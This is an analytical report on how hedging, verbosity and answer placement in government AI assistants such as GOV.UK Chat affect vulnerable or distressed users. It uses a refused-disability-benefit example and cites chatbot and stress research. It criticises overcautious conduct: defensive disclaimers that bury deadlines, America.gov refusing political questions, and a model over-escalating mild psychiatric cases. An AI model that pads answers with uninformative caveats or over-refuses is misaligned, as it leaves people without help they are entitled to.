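# The manner of an answer as a safety matter: hedging, length and answer placement in public-service AI assistants for vulnerable users

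## Public-service assistants and the manner of their answers

A public-service assistant is an AI system that answers the public's questions about government services, rights and duties. A person types or speaks a question in ordinary words, such as how to renew a passport or what childcare help a new parent can get, and receives a written reply. On an ordinary government website, people find and read the official guidance themselves. An assistant does part of that reading for them and writes a new answer to each question, so civil servants no longer choose every word the public reads.

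GOV.UK Chat is an assistant built by the United Kingdom's Government Digital Service, the team behind the GOV.UK website. The team opened it to users of the GOV.UK phone app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users at the time, who can opt in to the chat (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). The government hopes the assistant will relieve call centres, and thinks up to half of their calls concern questions it could handle. On the phone, an adviser may notice that a caller sounds lost and explain again, but someone reading the assistant's answer has to notice that something is missing before they can ask a follow-up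 question.

The White House launched a similar service, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. The General Services Administration runs the site, which uses the Gemini and Grok language models and links its answers to official pages (Scribner, 2026, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*). People can ask about benefits, deadlines and eligibility, speak their questions in English, Spanish or French, and upload a letter from an agency to ask what it means (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). The site cannot yet submit forms for them. Its makers promise "simple answers only from official government sources" (quoted in Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). Singapore began beta testing its own chatbot in August 2026. The agencies responsible said that it does not replace helplines or the officers who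 speak with the public (CNA, 2026, *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*).

### How an assistant produces an answer

The British government has published the most detail about how its assistant works. GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to a large language model, which writes the answer. The technical record *GOV.UK Chat*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, covers the version that the team tested in the app.

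Before anyone asks a question, the system removes documents likely to contain personal data, leaving about 100,000 of the site's more than 700,000 pages, and splits these along their headings into roughly 700,000 chunks. A second, smaller model converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search can match "they stopped my money" to guidance that uses none of those words.

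The system first checks each question for personal details such as phone numbers and card numbers, and a filter, or guardrail, blocks inappropriate requests. The language model also sorts questions by intent, separating greetings, requests for advice and questions that official guidance can answer. If guidance can answer the question, the system retrieves the closest chunks and re-ranks them to favour current and relevant documents. The model then receives those chunks with a system prompt, which contains the developers' standing instructions. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that these instructions tell the model to rely only on GOV.UK guidance and refer to GOV.UK's house style. Finally, a model checks the draft for language, tone, quality and any advice it might contain. If the draft passes, the user receives it with links to its sources and a reminder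 to check them.

Several parts of this chain can affect how an answer reads. The official pages contain caveats and exceptions. The model's training affects how long and cautious its answers are, which the developers can try to override in the system prompt. The final check may also matter, because the assistant "does not attempt to provide advice" and a filter against advice probably favours guarded wording, though the team has published no measurement of that effect. Advice is hard to separate from official guidance when a frightened person asks "What should I do?", because the guidance often tells people what to do.

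### What the GOV.UK Chat pilots measured

Before the launch, the team ran two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked a test version of the iPhone app 2,670 questions over four weeks. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. Assessors called an answer accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so the accuracy score may partly reflect how the answers were written. Many of the answers they marked as inaccurate dealt with only part of the question.

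The same post reports that 73% of app users found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied with it. These percentages come from a follow-up survey, and the post does not give the survey's size alongside them. However, its list of research methods includes only one survey for the app study, which had 45 responses and covered topics including usefulness and satisfaction. The percentages are almost certainly based on those 45 responses, since 33 out of 45 is 73% and 29 out of 45 is 64%. With a sample of that size, chance alone means the true share of users who found the assistant useful could be anywhere from about 59% to 84%, and people who return a survey may differ from those who do not.

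The pilots provide less evidence on whether people understood the answers. Participants said that the replies helped them decide what to do next, and 99 people each attempted five timed tasks in remote usability tests, but the post does not report what share of people could explain an answer correctly or went on to take the right step. It also does not report separate results for people in distress or people who read poorly. In one experiment, the team varied how answers were delivered. The 144 participants tried four speeds and three response modes, and satisfaction rose when answers came faster. The team's six evaluation criteria include factual accuracy and completeness, but not length, order or hedging.

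### Hedging, length and placement

Response manner is how an answer is put, with its facts held constant. Three features of it matter most here.

- **Hedging.** A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "in some cases". Many hedges carry information: "usually" tells a reader that exceptions exist. A defensive hedge is a hedge, disclaimer or referral that gives the reader no information bearing on the decision.
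- **Length.** A long answer can be long because the question needs it. Verbosity is material beyond what the question needs, and one can count it in words or in separate claims.
- **Placement.** The decision-critical statement is the sentence a reader must find and understand in order to take the right next step. Answer placement is where in the reply that sentence stands.

Replies from America.gov show that similar disclaimers can come before or after the answer. When Axios asked how to invest in a child's future, the reply opened with "I cannot give investment, tax, or legal advice" before describing some common methods. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) recorded a reply about presidential term limits that stated the constitutional rule first and ended with "I am not giving legal advice". Reporters selected these replies,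 so the examples do not show how often the site adds such disclaimers.

Manner differs from accuracy because two replies can contain the same true statements but draw the reader's attention to different ones. It also differs from tone, which is the attitude the wording conveys. Adding "I'm sorry to hear that" makes a reply warmer without changing where the deadline appears. Refusal differs from manner too, because it withholds the content. During its launch event, America.gov stopped answering questions about who won the 2020 election and began to reply that it could not answer political questions, a change that ABC News also reported. Rewording that refusal would not have told readers who won.

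An assistant that does not yet know which benefit a person means may do better to ask before answering. Kowalczyk, in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, describes a review of conversation logs from a system connected to GOV.UK content. Immediate answers could misinterpret what the user needed, and they tended to include redundant information and lead to dead ends. The placement of the answer becomes important once the assistant has enough information to give one.

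### An example: a refused disability benefit

Suppose someone in England or Wales has applied for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit that helps with the extra costs of a long-term illness or disability, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has refused the claim. The person is short of money, opens the letter in a panic and asks an assistant what to do. This person is a vulnerable user, meaning someone whose circumstances or abilities make harm from a misunderstood answer more likely or more serious.

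The correct first step is to ask the DWP to look at the decision again, which is officially called "mandatory reconsideration". It is free, and people usually have to ask within one month of the decision date, according to the GOV.UK guide *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)*. The guide allows later requests for a good reason, such as a stay in hospital. Turn2us' *Challenging a Personal Independence Payment (PIP) Decision*, last reviewed in April 2026, gives the same limit and warns that a challenge can also make an award lower or shorter. Citizens Advice's *Challenging a PIP decision* recommends a printed form, CRMR1, though a letter or phone call will also do. It adds that the DWP has to receive the form or letter within the month, so posting it on the last day is too late. Advicenow tells people who have missed the deadline to ask anyway. If the DWP does not change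 its decision, the person can appeal to an independent tribunal, normally within one month of the date on the reconsideration notice, according to Turn2us' *Get Mandatory Reconsideration Notice*.

An assistant could put these facts in the following way, which will serve as the direct reply:

> You can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to look at its decision again, but your form or letter must reach the DWP within one month of the date on your decision letter. This is called mandatory reconsideration, and it is free. You can use form CRMR1 from GOV.UK or write a letter explaining why you disagree. You can phone instead, but you should follow up with a letter. If the month has passed, you can still ask, but you should give a good reason for the delay, such as a hospital stay. A different route may apply to you, so you should check your decision letter. If the DWP's new decision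 is still wrong, you can appeal to an independent tribunal, normally within one month of the date of that decision notice. Both the DWP and the tribunal can lower an award as well as raise it.

The buried reply contains the same facts about the procedure:

> Please note that this is general information and not legal or benefits advice, and that the right course may depend on your circumstances.
>
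> People who disagree with a benefit decision can challenge it, and the process may have more than one stage. A challenge does not always lead to a better result, because both the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and, at the later stage, an independent tribunal can lower an award as well as raise it. Anyone who still thinks the decision is wrong after the first stage can appeal to that tribunal, normally within one month of the date on the notice that closes the first stage. Some decisions may follow a different route, so it could be worth checking your decision letter.
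>
> The first stage is free and is officially called mandatory reconsideration. The DWP looks at its decision again. People generally use form CRMR1 from GOV.UK or write a letter explaining why they disagree, although it may also be possible to phone and then follow up with a letter. The DWP may accept a late request if there is a good reason for the delay, such as a hospital stay, but in most cases the form or letter would need to reach it within one month of the date on the decision letter. You may also wish to speak to an adviser about your situation.

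The direct reply is 138 words long and gives the step and its deadline in the first 32. The buried reply is 233 words long and gives the deadline for the first step after about 210. Its opening disclaimer is a defensive hedge, and so is its closing referral, because it names no adviser and no way to reach one. The warning about lower awards is true, but it matters little to someone with no award to lose, and the buried reply puts it before any mention of how to challenge the decision.

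The two replies differ in hedging, length and answer placement, so a trial comparing them could show that manner matters but not which feature was responsible. To find that out, researchers would have to change one feature at a time.

### From text to action

An answer helps a claimant only if they find the statement their decision depends on, understand it, believe it, remember it and act on it. Distress, a temporary state of fear, grief or pressure, can interfere with any of these steps.

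The buried reply is most likely to fail when readers try to find the answer. A person skimming it for a deadline will first see "within one month" in the sentence about the tribunal, and may think that limit applies now. Readers could also misunderstand either reply, even though both state the rule correctly. If the DWP dates its letter 3 March and it arrives on 10 March, the month runs from 3 March, so a claimant who counts from the day it arrives will set the deadline a week too late.

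The claimant has to believe both that the statement is true and that it applies to their case. "In most cases the form or letter would need to reach it" leaves room to hope that one's own case is different. But without any hedges, a claimant may read the time limit as absolute and give up after five weeks, when a late request could still succeed. The claimant also has to remember the answer, because the work happens away from the screen, perhaps days later. Acting on it means printing a form, filling it in and posting it, which a claimant without a printer may be unable to do however clear the wording is.

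Losses at each step compound. If nine in ten of the readers who reached each of the five steps got through it, only about 59% would end up acting correctly (0.9^5). The numbers are invented, and real readers go back, reread and ask other people. But the example shows why a good result at one step, such as a high score on a comprehension test, cannot replace evidence that people sent the form in time.

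## When the manner of an answer is a matter of safety

A claimant who misses the one-month limit for challenging a refused benefit may lose money they were entitled to, even if the assistant stated the limit correctly. Whether the assistant's developers should treat this as a safety failure depends on what counts as one. A safety property has a minimum level, a test and someone answerable for it, because its failure in foreseeable use can cause harm. Developers may exceed the minimum but may not go below it to gain something else.

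Most qualities of an assistant can be traded off against others, such as cost. The GOV.UK Chat team found that people were more satisfied when answers came faster, but it could reasonably accept slower answers that cost less to produce, because nobody loses a benefit by waiting a few more seconds. If a cheaper model put the deadline in the tenth sentence rather than the first, the government would save money, but claimants who stopped reading at the fifth sentence would not see the deadline and could lose a benefit.

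The argument for treating manner as a safety property has four premises:

1. A correct answer that a foreseeable user cannot use can cause harm.
2. Response manner changes how often that happens.
3. Vulnerable users are foreseeable.
4. Developers can control manner.

The conclusion is that the manner of an answer needs a minimum standard, a test and someone responsible for it. But all four premises could be true of a harm so slight that ordinary quality control would deal with it. The conclusion follows only if the harm is also sometimes serious. That is easy to accept for answers about a benefit deadline but false for answers about a library's opening hours, so the conclusion holds only for some answers.

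### How a correct answer can do harm

An answer that nobody can use may leave people worse off than before they asked, although it does not injure them in the way that a wrong drug dose does. Someone who has asked an assistant may not go on to phone the helpline or read the official guidance. They may also read just enough to believe that they have their answer.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, give an example from July 2026. They sent ChatGPT a misspelled message from an imaginary patient who was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. The reply listed common symptoms, recommended sips of water and bland food such as toast and bananas, set out some warning signs and only then asked about major medical conditions. If the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, the answer to that question could point to diabetic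 ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication. The researchers worry that a patient in pain would close the chat after the food advice, before reaching the question. Their example makes this kind of harm plausible but doesn't show how many people it would affect.

To find out whether an assistant leaves people worse off, researchers have to compare its users with people who rely on something else.

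### Bean and colleagues' study of chatbots and the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues made that comparison for health advice in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 UK adults through an online research platform, aiming for groups that resembled the national population. Each person worked through up to two of ten medical scenarios as though the symptoms were their own. For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

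Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to pick out what mattered. The researchers randomly assigned people to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models to test them without a person in between.

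| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

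On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone and in about 69% of conversations with users, but less than 34.5% of the users' own answers named one. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, the figure was 47% for the control group, who used their normal sources, and their lead over each chatbot group was statistically significant. All four groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care, and only 43% of responses were right.

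The drop from 95% to 69% arose as users described their cases, because in a conversation the model has only what the user types. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the information the model needed, and in nine of those 16 the user never added any more symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. The models also made mistakes. One based its reply on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case.

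People leave out important facts in other fields as well. In a pilot for *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots on Chinese civil cases, 16 undergraduates read about a real dispute for two minutes and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. The eight law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered essential, while the other eight included 68.1%, although their messages were almost as long. Sixteen students are too few for a reliable estimate, but the task resembles that of a claimant who has to explain a refused benefit without knowing which facts matter under the rules. In interviews for *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), six of 15 people who had asked chatbots about their health felt anxious about leaving out something important.

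The further drop from 69% to under 34.5% happened between the models' replies and the users' final answers. In about half or more of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the user did not go on to name one. The content of the replies contributed to this, and their wording or order may have too. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions that users then listed, 38.7% were right, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Putting the main answer first would not have helped much if that answer was the wrong condition. The study paid each participant only £2.25, so some may also have read the right name without bothering to type it.

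Bean and colleagues did not vary how the responses were written, so their results cannot show how much of the loss a shorter or better-ordered reply would have prevented. Their participants acted out scenarios that, the researchers note, lacked the urgency and stress of real illness. Distress might have made the losses larger, though people with real symptoms know their own bodies better than they know a script. The participants all spoke English, and the study took place between August and October 2024, with models that are now far behind the best.

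### Studies with newer models

Newer models do well when researchers test them alone. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave 60 written cases to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models recommended an acceptable level of care in 81.8% of responses. This figure is not directly comparable with the 56.3% average for the models Bean and colleagues tested alone, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues used a scale with four levels instead of five and accepted two answers for some cases.

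In the same experiment, the models' advice depended heavily on the form of the answer. On the four clear emergencies, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses when an exam-style prompt made them choose a letter, and in 50% when they answered a patient-style message in ordinary prose. All the prose answers that fell short still recommended same-day care. In 60% of the prose answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient first had to check or report. A clinician may find such an answer sensible, but it is unknown whether a frightened person would make the check and then go to hospital, because no patients took part.

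Trials in which people use newer models are rarer. Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China ran one that resembles Bean and colleagues' study and is almost five times as large. According to its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, the trial enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. Participants used either the Chinese language model DeepSeek or a search engine. The university appears not to have published the results, so it is not yet known whether better models have narrowed the gap between what a chatbot can answer and what its users learn from it.

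Tests without human participants have so far been a poor substitute for such trials, and a team that relied on them could wrongly conclude that its assistant was ready. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. They also did well on different scenarios than people did. Exam questions were no better as a guide. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

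### Whether manner matters and developers can control it

The claim that manner changes how often people fail to use a correct answer rests mainly on research into plain language, length, hedging and answer placement, which later sections examine. Studies at Google suggest that manner can also affect what people tell a chatbot. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who were asking prototype chatbots about their own health. In the first round, nine of ten participants answered at least one of the questions a chatbot asked after its reply. In the next round, the replies were longer, and the questions came sometimes at the end and sometimes in the middle. Only one participant in ten answered them directly. Others overlooked the questions or thought they were rhetorical.

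The second round also included people who wanted to know about treatments or general health, and who may have had less reason to describe symptoms, so the length and order of the replies cannot be the whole explanation. But if they are even partly responsible, a question that is hard to spot in a reply can leave the assistant without the facts it needs for its next answer. A claimant who overlooks "What is the date on your decision letter?" will get general advice about time limits instead of a specific deadline.

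Vulnerable people will inevitably use a public-service assistant. Benefits are a common subject on GOV.UK Chat, and many people who ask about them are ill, poor or caring for someone. Developers can be certain that some users will be in distress on a given day, though they cannot predict which ones.

There is good evidence that developers can control some features of an answer's manner, and weaker evidence for others. Hua and colleagues tested OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models on four invented patients, with and without an instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice. Nine of the 12 opening replies without the instruction gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything, compared with none of those with it. Ten of the 12 conversations with the instruction included a summary the patient could read to a clinician, while no reply without it did.

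The instruction was more reliable at putting questions before advice than at improving the questions. In the vomiting case, where the right advice depended on the patient's diabetes, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its opening reply, even with the instruction. Each model had only one conversation with each patient under each test condition, so the counts are weak evidence of how often the instruction would fail over thousands of conversations. A developer can probably ensure that a model asks questions before it gives advice, but may find it harder to ensure that it asks the right ones.

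### How regulators treat medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A device can work exactly as its makers intended and still hurt someone who misreads its display. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) calls this a use error. Roughly, the user does something, or fails to do something, that the manufacturer did not expect, and the result could cause harm and is not solely due to a device fault. The guidance defines use safety as "freedom from unacceptable use-related risk" and a critical task as one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all.

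The FDA's example of a blood glucose meter shows why correct information is not enough. The FDA divides using the meter into seven tasks, starting with inserting a test strip. In the last three, the user reads the displayed number, interprets it and decides what to do. Even if the number is accurate, the manufacturer still has to consider how people could go wrong in those steps and what harm would follow. The same applies to the deadline in an assistant's reply about a refused benefit.

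The guidance also lists literacy, health literacy, memory and emotional state among the traits that affect whether someone can operate a device. Under the guidance, manufacturers should consider people who are likely to use the device even if it was not intended for them, but they are not held responsible for reckless use or sabotage. Because the probability of a use error is hard to estimate in advance, the FDA puts more weight on how severe the harm would be.

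When manufacturers find a problem, the FDA usually prefers a design change to a new label or more training, since people may not have the label to hand and may forget the training. For an assistant, moving the deadline to the top of the reply would be a design change, while adding a line that asks users to read the whole reply would be a label. GOV.UK Chat's reminder to check the linked sources is also closer to a label, and people who find reading hardest need the most effort to follow it.

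The FDA revised the guidance in 2026 but kept its core expectations, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL. In May 2026 it also issued final guidance on the evidence that manufacturers should submit. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that when a modification affects critical tasks, the manufacturer may sometimes submit a rationale instead of new user tests if it has objective evidence that the existing protections still work. Replacing the language model in a public-service assistant is a modification of this kind, since the new model may order and hedge its answers differently.

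The comparison has limits. The FDA's guidance consists of recommendations and does not cover benefit assistants. It addresses injury and compromised medical care, whereas a claimant who misses a deadline loses money. A glucose meter also shows its number in the same place every time, so the manufacturer can test one display and apply the result to all the others. An assistant's replies vary, so its developers would have to test a sample and estimate how often the rest fall short.

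### Objections

Designing answers for safety uses largely the same methods as designing them for usability, but the aims can differ. Although the FDA treats human factors engineering and usability engineering as the same discipline, it separates safe and effective use from ease of use, efficiency and satisfaction, which it regards as welcome extras. People in Sayres and colleagues' second round tended to say they valued long, comprehensive answers, although most had passed over the questions in them. A team that aimed for satisfaction would have kept the long answers. Later in the same research, 130 people compared two chatbots and were more satisfied with the one that asked specific questions, but the researchers did not test whether either left people better informed.

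Another worry is that if "safety" covers every awkward sentence, the word will lose its meaning and developers will stop treating safety failures as urgent. It helps to limit the requirement to critical tasks, where a reader who misses the decision-critical statement could suffer serious harm. Within such a reply, the requirement would apply only to that statement and anything that makes it harder to find or understand. Harada (2026) makes a similar distinction for symptom advice in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, arguing that safety depends on the concrete next action and that generic language about urgency is not enough. Some tasks will remain hard to classify. Renewing a passport, for example, is routine for most people but urgent for someone whose mother is dying abroad.

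The objection that accuracy matters far more than manner is partly right. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of questions correctly, the accuracy the GOV.UK Chat pilots reached, and 60% of users (an invented figure) manage to act on what they read. Out of 100 people, 54 then act on a correct answer and six on a wrong one. Perfect accuracy would raise the 54 to 60. If better manner instead raised the share who act from 60% to 80%, 72 people would act on a correct answer, which in this example is three times the gain from perfect accuracy.

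However, the number who act on a wrong answer would also rise, from six to eight. Clearer answers do more good than harm only if the harm from acting on a wrong answer is less than a/(1 − a) times the benefit of acting on a right one, where a is the accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the limit is nine times. At 56.3%, the rate at which the models Bean and colleagues tested chose the right level of care on their own, it is 1.3 times, and the models' developers would have done better to work on accuracy first. The calculation assumes that clarity makes people equally likely to follow right and wrong answers. If clear errors are easier to spot than vague ones, the limit would be higher.

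The objection that protecting readers can patronise them is strongest when an assistant guesses who is vulnerable and tells those people less. A minimum standard that applies to everyone avoids this. The direct reply about the refused benefit withholds nothing from a confident reader, who can read on to the exceptions and the appeal. But a badly chosen minimum can still treat people as less capable than they are. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5.4 recognised all 28 emergencies but chose the right level of care for only 11 of the 28 mildest cases. A test that counted only missed emergencies would give it a perfect score, even though it recommended more help than people needed. A requirement for public-service assistants would have the same flaw if it counted missed deadlines but not the needless calls from people the assistant had frightened.

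### Two hard cases

A wrong answer can be easy to find and follow. In Bean and colleagues' study, two participants worked from the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment). Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised that person to seek emergency care. Its reply to the other suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended "resting in a dark, quiet room", as quoted in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

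The reply about the dark room was dangerous, but it would probably pass a test of manner because it was short and told the reader what to do. A better reply would have asked whether the headache had started suddenly. An assistant therefore has to meet a minimum for accuracy and a minimum for manner, and a high score on one cannot make up for failing the other. Two participants in the study explained their decisions partly by how human the chatbot seemed, and one of them remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Developers who remove hedges to make replies clearer may make wrong answers sound confident too.

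In the opposite case, the reader does find the buried answer. A patient claimant reads all 233 words of the reply, notes the deadline and posts the form in time. Nothing has gone wrong for this person, so it would be odd to call the outcome a use error. But safety depends on how an assistant performs across all its foreseeable users. If 95 out of 100 claimants find the deadline when it is buried and 99 find it when it is stated directly, then burying it means four more people in every hundred lose their chance to meet it. A developer who reads the chat logs and sees mostly satisfied users could easily miss those four, especially if they closed the chat believing they had understood.

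## What distress and limited literacy do to reading and memory

Some claimants who miss a buried deadline have always found official writing hard. Others usually read well but read badly on the day a refusal letter arrives. Developers can recruit people with limited literacy to test an assistant's replies, but recruiting people in the middle of a crisis is much harder. Most of what researchers know about distress therefore comes from laboratory studies and from people playing the part of someone receiving bad news.

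### Lasting limits and passing states

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information. *Addressing health literacy in patient decision aids* (McCaffery, Holmes-Rovner and colleagues, 2013) divides it into three levels. Functional literacy covers basic reading, writing and knowledge of how services work. Communicative literacy is the ability to get information from other people and discuss it with them. Critical literacy is the ability to analyse information in order to decide. People need the same skills outside medicine. A claimant needs the functional level to read a decision letter, the communicative level to tell an assistant what the letter says, and the critical level to judge whether an answer that holds "in most cases" applies to their own.

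McCaffery and colleagues cite estimates that about 36% of American adults have basic or below-basic health literacy, and other developed countries have a similar problem. In 14 of 16 studies, people with lower health literacy knew less about their health. Those studies don't prove that weak reading was the cause, since people who read poorly often differ from others in income and schooling too. In two further studies, patients with weaker communicative skills asked fewer questions. This matters for chatbots, which rely on users to ask when an answer is unclear.

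A second language or a disability can also make answers harder to use, and the difficulty can last for years. Someone who speaks fluent English at work may never have come across the phrase "mandatory reconsideration". A blind person using a screen reader hears a reply in order and cannot glance down the page for a date.

Fear, grief and money worries come and go, so a user profile that records age, language and reading level will usually miss them. Suppose a retired English teacher asks what happens to a joint benefit claim two days after his wife's death. His profile describes a fluent, educated reader with no disability, which was a fair description a week earlier. He may mention the death in his message, but he may just type "joint claim one person now". A profile can also wrongly mark a man with dyslexia as vulnerable when he is calmly checking a library's opening hours.

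Distress and limited literacy can affect the same person at once. Someone who already reads slowly may also have less attention to give to reading after receiving an eviction notice.

### Cognitive load theory

Cognitive load theory offers an explanation for why both groups might struggle with the same reply. The educational psychologist John Sweller developed it in the 1980s to explain why some teaching materials work better than others. It is based on the limits of working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using. Most estimates for young adults put its capacity at three to five items, though an item can be a familiar group, such as a whole phrase.

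The theory distinguishes intrinsic load, which a task requires, from extraneous load, which its presentation adds. Challenging a refused disability benefit has some intrinsic load however well an assistant explains it, because there are two stages, each with a one-month limit that starts on a different date. The buried reply from the earlier example adds extraneous load. It mentions "the notice that closes the first stage" before explaining what the first stage is, so the reader has to keep an undefined term in mind for several sentences.

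A skilled reader recognises whole phrases and uses little working memory on the words themselves. A weak reader uses more, which leaves less for working out what the sentence means. Distress could have a similar effect if worried thoughts also take up working memory.

Sweller and others also described a redundancy effect. If a diagram makes sense by itself, students who also receive a text repeating its content often learn less than students who see only the diagram. They have to process both and check whether the two agree. A chatbot that gives an answer, restates it and then summarises it may create the same extra work for its readers.

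Researchers dispute several parts of the theory. They can seldom measure the two kinds of load separately, and many studies just ask learners to rate their mental effort. That makes it easy to blame any failure on extraneous load afterwards. Earlier versions included a third kind, germane load, meaning the effort of building understanding, but Sweller later stopped treating it as a separate source. An explanation that is redundant for an expert, and slows them down, may be essential to a beginner. Most of the experiments involved students learning a subject, whereas someone using an assistant usually needs to find one step and can reread the reply as often as they like.

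### Acute stress and working memory

Laboratory experiments give the best evidence on whether stress reduces working memory. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined 51 studies with a total of 2,486 participants. Executive functions are the mental processes people use to plan and control their attention. In a typical study, experimenters had some people give a speech to a panel of judges or hold a hand in ice-cold water, then compared their performance on mental tasks with that of an unstressed group.

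The researchers measured the effect as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The effect on working memory was small, with a g of −0.197 (95% confidence interval −0.330 to −0.064). The average stressed person would therefore score below about 58% of unstressed people, compared with 50% if stress made no difference.

The loss was larger when the task was hard. On tasks that pushed working memory near its limit, such as judging whether each letter matches the one three places earlier, g was −0.303. On easier tasks it was −0.049, too small to distinguish from zero. Cognitive load theory predicts this pattern, because an easy task leaves spare capacity that stress can use up without hurting performance. If reading works the same way, distress would harm readers of the buried reply more than readers of the direct one.

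However, the hard and easy tasks mostly came from different studies, which may have differed in other ways. When Shields and colleagues adjusted for how carefully each study had controlled for confounders, the difference between hard and easy tasks fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). They also estimated that a hard task in a very carefully controlled study would show an effect of −0.519, so the average of −0.197 may understate the effect of stress in demanding conditions.

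Stress also made people worse at ignoring irrelevant information (g = −0.208) and at switching between rules (g = −0.300, from only six studies with 280 people). It made them better at holding back an automatic action (g = 0.296). The finding about ignoring irrelevant information matters most for a reply that opens with disclaimers, but it is disputed. In a commentary also titled *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, Dang (2017) argued that the researchers had put several tasks in the wrong category. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the categories were consistent with earlier research.

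These experiments tested reactions to letters, numbers and cards, so they did not directly test how people read a paragraph. They also left out chronic stress, such as months of debt, because experimenters cannot ethically impose it. In the laboratory, more severe stress did more harm to working memory, which suggests that a real eviction notice could have a larger effect than putting a hand in cold water. But laboratory studies of older adults have not found the same loss, so the average effect may not apply to pensioners.

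Stress generally makes it harder to retrieve information from long-term memory, but it can help people store new information. A frightened claimant might remember the assistant's answer quite well the next day, yet be unable to recall it during a tense phone call.

### What people remember after bad news

Medical researchers have come closer to a frightened claimant's situation by studying what people remember after a doctor gives them terrible news. For ethical reasons, many use analogue patients, who watch a recorded consultation and imagine being the patient.

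Visser, Tollenaar and colleagues (2017), in *Are psychophysiological arousal and self-reported emotional stress during an oncological consultation*, showed 181 students a video in which a surgeon tells a patient about advanced cancer of the oesophagus. The surgeon spends just under two minutes on the diagnosis and prognosis, then four and a half minutes on treatment, side effects and practical arrangements. The researchers recorded the students' heart rate, blood pressure and sweating, and asked how they felt. A day later they phoned the students and gave them an unexpected memory test.

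The students scored 90% on open questions about the diagnosis and prognosis, but 52% on open questions about everything else. On multiple-choice questions with three options, they scored 96% and 74%. People refused a benefit may similarly remember the refusal more clearly than the address or the deadline. But these results do not show that emotion caused the gap. The diagnosis was simpler than the details that followed in the video, so calm viewers might have shown the same gap.

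Surprisingly, students who reacted more strongly did not remember less. The researchers compared 32 measures of stress with memory and, after adjustments, found only one weak correlation, which was probably due to chance. The study was large enough to detect a small relationship most of the time. Poorer functional health literacy was correlated with lower recall (r = −0.22), even though all the participants were university students. That correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in recall, but it is larger than the correlation for any stress measure.

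Visser and colleagues found no evidence that students who were more upset remembered less. But all the students saw the same bad news, so there was no calm group to compare them with. The results therefore leave open whether bad news lowers everyone's recall by a similar amount.

#### Trials of reassurance

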